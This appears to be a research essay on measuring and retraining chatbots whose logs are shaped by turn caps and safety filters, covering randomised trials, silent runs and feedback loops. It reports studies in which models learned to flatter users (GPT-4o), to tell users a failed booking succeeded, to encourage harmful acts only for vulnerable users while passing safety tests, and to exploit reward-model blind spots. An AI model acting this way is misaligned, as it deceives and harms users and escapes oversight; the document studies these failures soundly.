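*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated 32,555 conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots. Without a system prompt written for teenagers, failure rates on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points when the teenager pushed back, and more than 80% of the chatbots got worse. Two models with equally good first replies could therefore have very different failure rates when users push back.

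A trial can avoid the assumption by assigning whole accounts at random and comparing how their conversations turn out. The comparison includes everything users do in response to the replies. Such a trial can't use replayed logs to make its estimates more precise in the same way, so it needs more users.

### Randomising a cap

A developer that caps conversations at 5 turns could raise the cap to 30 for a random 2% of accounts. Some of those accounts' conversations would then reach turns 6 to 30, which the 5-turn cap censors. Each of these later turns would get a weight of 50 (1/0.02), as with the censoring weights described earlier, except that the developer knows the probability because they set it.

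The trial would also show how much expecting a cap changes the turns before it. Assigning accounts rather than chats to groups keeps a person who starts a new chat in the same group, so the developer can compare whole tasks.

The comparison should include everyone in both groups, even people who stop at turn 2. Comparing only the exempt users who passed turn 5 with the capped group would bring selection bias back, because users who get that far have longer tasks or more patience.

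How long such a trial takes depends on how rare the failure is. If it occurs in 1 of 10,000 long chats, the chance of seeing none in n chats is 0.9999ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the developer needs

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 30,000.

Collecting the 30,000 long chats needed takes 30 days if 1,000 exempt chats run long each day. If the developer exempts 1,000 chats a day but only one in ten goes past the old cap, it takes 300 days, and the developer may well have replaced the model by then. Detecting a more common failure, one that occurs in 3% of long chats, takes only 99 of them.

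A developer also learns little about a failure's rate from seeing it once. To detect that a new model has halved the rate to 1 in 20,000, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the developer needs about 470,000 long chats with each model. All these figures assume that the chats are independent and that the developer recognises every failure.

### Randomising a filter's borderline decisions

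A trial that switched a safety filter off for some users would show them the most dangerous drafts. A tie-breaker design avoids this by randomising only the doubtful cases. For instance, the filter could pass every draft that scores below 0.4, block every draft that scores above 0.6, and pass or block the rest with equal probability.

A coin toss decides whether users see each draft in the middle band, so each displayed draft there has a known propensity of 50% and gets a weight of two. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, users would never see drafts that score between 0.5 and 0.6. The coin toss shows them some of these drafts, which removes the selective-labels bias for that range, but it provides no data on drafts that score 0.9.

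Owen and Varian (2018), in *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design*, calculate how much the coin tosses help. If a share Δ of cases is randomised, the design is

1 + 3Δ²(2 − Δ²)

times as efficient as comparing cases on either side of a fixed threshold. Randomising 20% of cases gives 1.24, 50% gives 2.3, and a full trial gives 4, so the full trial needs a quarter as many cases for the same precision.

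The formula assumes evenly spread scores, linear relationships and a treatment that half of the subjects receive, but a safety filter blocks far fewer than half of all drafts. A design that randomises only the second-highest tenth of scores is a closer match. For that design, Owen and Varian found that the variance of the most important coefficient was about 60% of its variance in a similar threshold comparison. They also found little to gain from a finer scale of probabilities, so it is enough to decide treatment by coin toss within one band.

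*A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (2022) presents these designs as a compromise between statistical and ethical aims. Owen and Varian describe how the two conflicted in the Lanarkshire milk experiment, where some schools gave the milk to the children they thought needed it most. This may have been the best use of the milk, but it badly damaged the measurement of its effect.

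### Running a new filter silently

A developer can also run a new filter on live traffic without letting it block anything. The log records which replies the filter would have blocked and how users reacted to them. Those reactions would be missing if the filter had blocked the replies. The developer can therefore count false alarms before the filter withholds any good answers. Microsoft's "annotate only" setting allows this.

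*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a silent run of a checker for an AI agent in production. On the first run, a rule for detecting repeated boilerplate flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately shared. This false alarm would have recurred daily. After a fix the same day, the checker ran for 26 days without an alert.

This is good evidence that silent runs catch obvious mistakes, but weaker evidence that the checker is ready. By the formula above, even after 26 clean days, the checker could still raise a false alarm on up to 11% of days. The checker also never fired, so the run didn't show whether the checker could catch a real failure in live use.

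Silent runs work only for a filter stricter than the current one, because the logs still lack users' reactions to drafts that the current filter blocks. A silent run also can't show what users do when they see the new filter's stock message.

Hospitals use the same approach. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a system whose outputs radiologists couldn't see, so it had no effect on patients' care. *AI as an intervention* recommends that such trials measure an early outcome that correlates with the one that matters. For a chat filter, that early outcome might be whether annotators agree with its decisions, but testing whether blocking helps users requires a trial in which the filter blocks content.

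### Weighing the risk to users

In 30,000 long chats, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 should happen about three times. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on what the company would do without the trial. If it plans to lift the cap anyway and expects a million long chats a month, skipping the trial would mean about 100 failures in the first month. If it would have kept the cap, the trial causes about three failures that would not otherwise have happened.

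Keeping the cap also makes users lose their place in long tasks and leaves developers training models without evidence about late turns. These drawbacks can justify a trial when the likely failure is a repetitive or muddled answer, but they are a poor reason to run one when the model might encourage someone to harm themselves, especially if the company already suspects that long chats weaken its safeguards.

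Silent runs raise a similar problem. If a new filter flags a dangerous reply and the product shows the reply anyway, the company has recorded a warning and withheld it. *Transforming sepsis management* makes this point about medical AI run silently, where withholding potentially useful warnings complicates informed consent and equipoise, the principle that a trial should begin with real uncertainty about which option is better. Silent runs are easiest to defend when the existing filter stays on and staff can act on the worst alerts.

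Several milder designs reduce the risk, but each weakens the evidence. One is to recruit volunteers. After the GPT-4o update that flattered users, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) announced plans for an opt-in "alpha" phase in some cases. Randomising among volunteers gives a fair comparison, but only for the kind of person who volunteers. Children and people in crisis, who may face the highest risk, will mostly be missing.

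Another option is to monitor the trial closely. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a silent run first, then a limited rollout with monitoring and stopping criteria set in advance. If the developer also ends individual chats that look dangerous, it again has to correct for informative censoring.

A product can also warn users instead of stopping them. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser tool that uses a second AI model to flag problems such as flattery or overconfidence in a chatbot's replies. Users can ignore the flags and carry on, so the conversation stays in the log. In a two-week study of 45 frequent chatbot users, nearly all reported greater awareness of AI's risks, but this didn't necessarily lead to a discernible change in behaviour. Warnings that have little effect on behaviour also distort the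 log little, but they are less promising as protection. The study was too small to show whether warnings prevent rare harms.

Testing with simulated users, like the teenagers in the study by Mock and colleagues, puts no real people at risk. Despite the limits described earlier, it can show which scenarios are too dangerous to include in a live trial.

### Comparing cases on either side of a threshold

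Some evidence requires no new exposure. If a filter blocks drafts that score 0.5 or more, a draft that scores 0.49 is probably much like one that scores 0.51, but only the 0.49 draft reaches the user. Comparing outcomes on either side of the threshold is a natural experiment, in which the existing rule roughly stands in for random assignment. This partly corrects for selective labels, because users' reactions to drafts just below the threshold indicate how they would have reacted to drafts just above it.

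In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) used this method on 412 million Facebook comments. They chose it partly because a randomised trial would have left harmful comments online and malicious users could have exploited the trial.

The threshold was fuzzy because user reports could get a low-scoring comment deleted and other systems could spare a high-scoring one. The researchers therefore divided the jump in the outcome at the threshold by the jump in the share of comments deleted. For example, if deletions rose from 10% to 60% and later violations fell from 0.25 to 0.20 per user, the effect of a deletion would be −0.05 / 0.5, or 0.1 fewer violations.

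In the week after a first deletion, users had about 0.12 fewer comments hidden or deleted than users just below the threshold, who averaged 0.23. They also posted 4.6 fewer comments than that group's average of 13. Over four weeks, the drop in rule-breaking was significant, but the drop in posting no longer was.

If chatbot users respond similarly, a block changes the later log as well as the current exchange, because the user may stop asking risky questions or ask them elsewhere. The developer could measure this with saved filter scores. But blocked users may rephrase until they get through, which would leave too many persistent users in the group just below the threshold. The developer can reduce this problem by using only each user's first borderline message, as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did with comments.

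The result holds only for comments that scored near the deletion threshold. Facebook already hid many comments that scored just below it, so the study compared deletion with hiding, not with leaving the comment alone. The method also uses little of the data. From 412 million comments, the one-week analysis of first deletions included about 162,000 users.

### Extending the method to more complicated systems

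A real product may combine several scores and choose between showing, rewriting, rerouting and blocking. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2023) extends the threshold method to such systems, including those that make no random choices. It defines an approximate propensity score as the average probability of an action among inputs very close to the one observed. For a deterministic filter with a smooth boundary, this score is 0 or 1 away from the boundary and one half on it.

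To calculate it, the analyst changes the input scores slightly many times, reruns the decision rule and counts how often each action results. Cases where more than one action appears are close enough to a boundary to be useful. A regression on those cases estimates β, the difference in average reward between each action and a baseline action. The value of a new policy π is then

V(π) = V(current) + E[ Σ β(a) × (π(a|X) − current(a|X)) ].

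For example, suppose the current product satisfies 70% of users, and showing a borderline draft instead of blocking it raises satisfaction by 40 percentage points. If a looser filter would show another 2% of drafts, predicted satisfaction is 70 + 0.02 × 40 = 70.8%.

The formula assumes that β is the same for every input. This is doubtful for a safety filter, which exists because showing some drafts is far worse than showing others. Narita and colleagues note that if the assumption fails, the estimate for a deterministic system holds only on the decision boundary. The estimate can still guide a small change in the threshold. They applied the method to coupons at the online marketplace Mercari, where extrapolating is much safer than it would be for a medical dose, and predicted that offering the coupons to more customers would bring in more revenue than it cost.

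### Raising a cap in stages

Raising the turn cap in stages, as Microsoft did for Bing Chat, also adds later turns to the logs. Comparing failures before and after each increase isolates the effect of the cap only if the model, the filters and the mix of users stayed the same.

A developer can avoid much of this problem by randomising who gets the increase first. Suppose half the accounts move from a 5-turn cap to a 10-turn cap while the rest wait, and the developer updates the model on the same day. Failures per 1,000 tasks fall from 10 to 9 in the group with the higher cap, and from 10 to 6 in the group that waits. A before-and-after comparison would suggest that longer chats did no harm. The comparison between groups shows that they added 3 failures per 1,000 tasks with the updated model, but it can't show what they would have added with the old one.

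Changes can also interact, so testing them one at a time may miss a problem. In its early assessment of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the model's flattery in combination. Testing every combination of three changes takes eight versions, each with its own group of users.

OpenAI had also compared the combined update with the old model in small live tests, and users seemed to like it. The measures included thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and a flattering model can do well on all of these. Random assignment made the groups comparable, but thumbs ratings still didn't measure honesty. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had responded well.

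Even a well-run series of increases provides evidence only up to the highest cap tested. If it stops at 30 turns, the failure rate at turn 31 remains unknown, just as the rate at turn 6 was under the original cap.

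## What happens when a model is retrained on logs that its own safeguards shaped?

Retraining mostly fixes the failures that appear in the log, so the failure rate in the log falls much faster than the model's actual failure rate. With each round, safeguards keep a larger share of the remaining failures out of the log.

Suppose two types of failure would each affect 2% of conversations without safeguards. The first type is fully visible in the log, but safeguards hide 90% of the second, for instance because a filter blocks those replies or a turn cap ends the conversation before the failure appears. Suppose also that a round of training halves the rate of a fully visible failure, and that the cut shrinks in proportion to the share that is visible. Each round then multiplies the first rate by 0.5 and the second by 0.95.

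| Rounds of retraining | Visible type | Mostly hidden type | Failures in the log | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00% | 2.00% | 2.20% | 4.00% |
| 1 | 1.00% | 1.90% | 1.19% | 2.90% |
| 3 | 0.25% | 1.71% | 0.42% | 1.96% |
| 5 | 0.06% | 1.55% | 0.22% | 1.61% |
| 10 | 0.00% | 1.20% | 0.12% | 1.20% |

After five rounds, logged failures have fallen by 90%, but true failures have fallen by only 60%. The true failure rate was less than twice the logged rate at the start and is now more than seven times the logged rate.

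While the safeguards work, users experience only the 0.22%. The 1.6% matters if the developer removes the safeguards, if a user gets around them, or if another product uses the same model without them.

### When the safeguard comes off

A developer who sees so few failures in the log may conclude that the safeguard is no longer needed. If the developer removes it after round five, logged failures rise from 0.22% to 1.6%. The developer may then blame the latest version of the model, although it is the best so far.

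Both types are now fully visible, so the next round halves the second type as well, from 1.55% to 0.77%. Five rounds without the safeguard bring it down to 0.05%. Retraining eventually corrects the problem, but users encounter the failures in the meantime. If the safeguard is a filter, the developer can avoid much of this exposure by saving blocked drafts and having annotators label them, but a turn cap leaves no drafts to label.

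With the safeguard still on, the rate of the second type of failure takes about 14 rounds of retraining to halve. That is about three days for Cursor, which retrains every five hours, and more than two years for a company that retrains every two months. If the safeguard hid every failure of this type, its rate would never fall.

A team could speed this up by looking at which failures remain in the log. The second type makes up 9% of logged failures at the start and 71% after five rounds, so a team that always worked on the most common type would eventually turn to it. This works only if the few logged examples resemble the hidden failures, and replies that get past a filter often don't.

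Retraining can also make hidden failures more common. Suppose a new version reduces the visible type by 0.1 percentage points and raises the mostly hidden type by 0.5. Logged failures fall by 0.05 points while true failures rise by 0.4, so the change would pass a release check based on the log. Cursor's broken tool calls were an extreme case. The pipeline discarded all of them, and training made them more common.

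### Why a stable model may not be the best one

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of models that change the data they later learn from. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome being predicted. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely.

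Let θ be a model's parameters, D(θ) the data that result from deploying it, and ℓ(Z; θ) its loss on a data point Z. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(Z; θ) ], with Z drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if retraining on its own data returns the same model:

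θ = the θ′ that minimises E[ ℓ(Z; θ′) ], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is +1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where ε measures how strongly the prediction affects the coin. If μ and ε are both 0.2 and X is +1, a model with θ = 0.2 predicts a 70% chance of heads, but that prediction raises the true chance to 74%. Retraining raises θ to 0.24, then 0.248, and it converges to the stable point μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, where the predicted and true chances are both 75%.

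The optimal point is μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.33. That model predicts 83% when the true rate is 77%, yet its average squared error is lower (0.183 against 0.188) because its exaggerated prediction makes the coin more predictable. "Optimal" here means only that the average error is lowest. A model can reach that optimum partly by making outcomes easier to predict, which for a chat assistant could include changing what users want.

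If a safeguard hides the second type of failure completely, a model with no visible failures and a 2% rate of hidden ones is stable, because the log contains nothing to correct. The model is also optimal if the developer measures loss only on the log, where its loss is zero. Under the theory, another model can be better only if the loss includes failures missing from the log.

Stability is also much easier to check than optimality. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer can confirm stability with data from one model, but to confirm optimality they would need to know what data every other possible model would produce.

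Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, shaped like a single bowl) and small changes to the model cause sufficiently small changes in the data. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal points are close together. Neither result is very reassuring for a filtered assistant, because the loss of a large neural network isn't convex, and a slight change in wording can move a whole category of replies across a filter's threshold and out of the log.

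### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o is a well-documented case of user feedback making a model worse. Among other changes, the update added ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI thinks these ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy or good judgement.

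The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. Besides flattering users, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

None of the pre-launch tests were designed to measure sycophancy. The offline tests, like the live trial described earlier, generally looked good, and some expert testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when live trials look good.

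*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that preference training makes a model more sycophantic if sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the original model's high-reward replies. For example, if 20% of all replies are sycophantic but 30% of the highest-scoring ones are, training increases sycophancy. A filter could create this imbalance by blocking frank replies on sensitive subjects more often than soothing ones, although nobody has reported that this happened with GPT-4o.

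The GPT-4o case is good evidence that ratings can favour agreeable replies. But we can't use it to estimate how much a cap or filter distorts ratings, because OpenAI changed several parts of the training at once and didn't compare versions with and without a safeguard.

The Sunday fix also affected the logs. Within a few days, users talked to the old model, the new model, and the new model with a corrective system prompt. Anyone who trained on that week's logs without separating the three would underestimate how sycophantic the new model was.

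### A filter inside the loop

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already run a similar loop for several rounds with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model that initially behaved well in nearly all their tests. In each round, the model talked to the users, received the equivalent of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and was then trained on them.

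Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, users asked the model to book a flight, and the booking tool failed without their seeing it. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when users wanted approval for them.

The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and behaved well with the rest. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the original model's. In a log of 10,000 conversations like these, about 200 would involve the vulnerable users, so the problem would barely change average ratings and harm rates.

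In the next experiment, GPT-4o-mini removed harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model could still become consistently harmful by learning from borderline conversations the filter let through.

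One version kept the rejected conversations as negative examples. Cursor fixed its problem with broken tool calls this way, but here the change had no clear advantage. Cursor could penalise every broken call because they are easy to detect, but training can't penalise subtle manipulation that the filter misses.

Adding ordinary safety data to each round didn't help much either, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer but remained harmful in the therapy setting.

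These users were artificial, and many were much easier to exploit than most real people. The models are also old and small by current standards. The rates of harm are therefore a poor guide to current products, but training could get around a filter in the same way whenever a model learns from filtered conversations.

### What fresh data can stabilise

Some recent theory is more optimistic about retraining. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves that retraining can recover a real signal even when the model's own influence on the data is much stronger. In his example, a video site predicts how long people will watch each video and gives the top videos more prominence, which increases their watch time. Let f* be a video's quality, f the current prediction, and αf* + βf the average watch time that results. Retraining with a penalty δ on large predictions gives

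next f = (αf* + βf) / (1 + δ).

Suppose watch time is 10% quality and 90% the model's influence (α = 0.1, β = 0.9), with no penalty. Two videos have qualities of 1 and 2, but the first model predicts 5 for the worse one and 1 for the better one. Each round of retraining removes a tenth of the remaining error, so the better video doesn't overtake the worse one until round 16.

If β is more than 1, unpenalised predictions grow without limit, but a large enough δ makes them converge. With β = 2 and δ = 4, each round closes 60% of the remaining gap between the current and final predictions. The penalty makes the final predictions too small but keeps the videos in the right order, as long as β is the same for all of them. If β is 0.5 for one video and 0.8 for another of the same quality, unpenalised retraining gives the second a score 2.5 times as high. A safeguard that acts mainly on medical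 questions could create a similar distortion between topics.

Hardt's proof also assumes that deployment can make a situation much rarer in the data but never remove it completely. A cap for all users or a filter that blocks every dose breaks this assumption. Also, "stable" means only that a signal doesn't depend on the model. If the same filter shows the same stock message in every round, users' annoyance at it is stable too, and the retrained model could learn from that annoyance as readily as from quality.

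Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models trained partly on their own output. If a fixed share of each round's data comes from a real source and the rest from the previous model, the gap between the model and the source shrinks by that share each round. With 10% real data, removing nine-tenths of the gap takes about 22 rounds. The gap closes much more slowly if the developer keeps all the old data and adds a new batch each round. If 10% of each batch is real, halving the remaining gap takes roughly a thousand times as many rounds as the developer has already completed.

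In both cases, the model converges to whatever the source contains. Even new messages from a product with a 5-turn cap include no sixth turns, so training on them would lead the model towards conversations that end by the fifth turn. To learn about later turns, the developer needs data collected without the cap, such as conversations from a randomly exempted group.

*Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) studies data that change partly because of the model and partly for outside reasons, such as the season or a new policy. If at least half the data in every round come from outside the model's influence, retraining can tolerate twice as strong a response to the model and still track the stable point. But the stable point moves as the outside world changes, so a retrained model falls behind when that change is rapid. Outside changes can make the loop more stable without revealing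 hidden failures, because the developer still observes them through the same caps and filters.

### When users' preferences change too

Users may come to prefer whatever a model shows them most. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models a loop in which users choose their favourite outputs, the next model trains on those choices, and users' tastes drift towards the new model's output. If each model trains only on these choices, an output with a large enough early advantage can displace all others.

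One experiment repeatedly retrained an image generator using simulated users. At first, about 10% of its pictures showed aeroplanes. When the users initially preferred aeroplanes, that share rose above 95% within 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats became dominant instead. When 90% of each round's training data came from a fixed set of real photographs, the ten types of picture stayed about equally common whichever preference the users started with.

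The paper also proves that enough reference data leads to the same outcome from any starting point. With the experiment's settings, the proof guarantees this only if fewer than one image in ten billion is user-selected, yet the loop stayed stable when one in ten was. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this limit describes a worst case, so the experiment is the better guide to how much reference data a real system might need. They also tested a second kind of image generator and a small text model, GPT-2.

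Their last experiment is more relevant to safeguards. They wanted each of four types of picture to make up at least 8% of the output, and assumed that real photographs of those types were expensive to collect. With equal numbers of all ten types in the reference data, making half the training data real cost 41,000 units and left all four types below 8%. Raising the real share to 80% met the target but cost 65,600 units. Choosing the mix deliberately met it for 44,043 units, with a third of the data real.

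The photographs were outside the loop because no user had selected them and no earlier model had generated them. A developer could similarly collect long conversations or sensitive questions outside the product, focusing on the kinds that the safeguards remove most often. Focusing on the right kinds would be difficult if nobody knew which were missing.

### Anchors and penalties

Other methods try to stabilise the loop without outside data. In *Don't Let Bandit Feedback Pull Continual LLM-Recommender Updates Off Target*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) studied recommendation systems built on language models, where the log contains reactions only to items that an earlier version showed. They first trained a system by rewarding it for repeating items users had responded to and penalising it for repeating items users had ignored. Over successive rounds, it came to reproduce about 60% of the items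 users had responded to and almost none of the ignored ones, even though users may have ignored an item because they didn't notice it.

The proposed remedy, Anchored Bandit Policy Optimization, modifies a training method that generates a group of recommendations and scores each one against the group's average. It replaces one member of the group with the item the old system actually showed, called the anchor. Suppose one of eight recommendations matches an item the user clicked. It receives a reward of 1 and the others receive 0, so its standardised score is about 2.6. If the anchor replaces one of the others, two of the eight receive a reward of 1, and the score for copying the old choice falls to about 1.7. The anchor also softens the penalty for repeating an item the user ignored.

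Kim and colleagues also weight the anchor by its propensity, and add a reward based on the model's confidence when a user doesn't respond. Their method improved accuracy on Amazon and MovieLens data, and they report that it generally attracted more clicks than competing methods in a live service, where it remains in use.

The anchor comes from the log, so the safeguard still shapes it. Using an anchor makes the system less likely to copy past successes blindly, but an item that a filter always withheld can never become an anchor, and propensity weights can't recover it either.

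Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse a loop in which the developer keeps retraining the reward model on feedback about the assistant's latest replies. Each reply earns a score and also changes the reward model that will score later replies. Standard training does not account for this second effect. The paper shows that the assistant can then exploit the reward model's blind spots with low-quality replies that score well and produce feedback that reinforces the original errors.

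The method penalises the assistant for steering the reward model in this way. It prevented the collapse in controlled settings and in a test with a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B. But it adds no information about what a filter hid, so a blind spot caused by missing data would probably remain.

### Choosing what counts as success

In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), the result of repeated retraining depends on who decides which attempts a model learns from. A small model, Qwen3-0.6B, attempted 30 purchases a day in a simulated online shop and trained each night on the attempts that a judge accepted. When the judge knew the true outcome, the model's score on a separate test rose from about 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week, and it stayed near that level in a year-long run.

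When the model judged its own attempts with access to the user's reaction, its average score over five year-long runs peaked at 52 around day 6, fell back to 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5. Part of the difference may come from the training, because the self-judging model also learned from retries and preference pairs.

Kongsilp then used a separate model to interpret users' reactions. One version misclassified polite thanks as success, such as when a user thanked the assistant for trying and left without buying anything. Three of its five runs collapsed after training on such failures on the first night. A stricter version trained only on clear verdicts, and four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks.

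By day 60, those four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most a tenth of the attempts they had learned from were failures. They had accepted about two attempts a day, compared with about twenty for the judge that knew the outcome. The small number of examples may explain the decline, but Kongsilp leaves the cause open, and some earlier runs with even fewer examples had held their gains for two weeks. Whatever the cause, a very strict data filter may not be safe even if the data that passes it is clean.

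Clear verdicts also failed when users couldn't check the result. In a customer-service test, simulated customers didn't know whether the agent had changed their booking or order. In about 80% of the conversations that the stricter judge accepted, the agent had failed but the customer had thanked it. A larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, went from completing 23% of tasks to 4% after 30 days.

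The true outcome can be checked independently of the user's reaction, so it avoids this problem. A safeguard still affects which outcomes are available, because a developer can check only attempts that took place. If a cap ended a conversation early, there is no final outcome to check.

In the customer-service test, the larger model's overall success rate fell from 23% to 13% even when it learned from accurate outcomes. Almost three-quarters of the successful conversations in its training data were about airlines. Its success on airline tasks rose from 28% to 35%, but its success on telecom tasks, which it wasn't trained on, fell from 32% to 10%. The airline gain could be chance, since there were only three runs and the tests were small, but telecom scores fell in all three runs. Safeguards that remove late turns and sensitive topics from a log unbalance it in a similar way, and correct labels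 on the remaining conversations wouldn't fix that.
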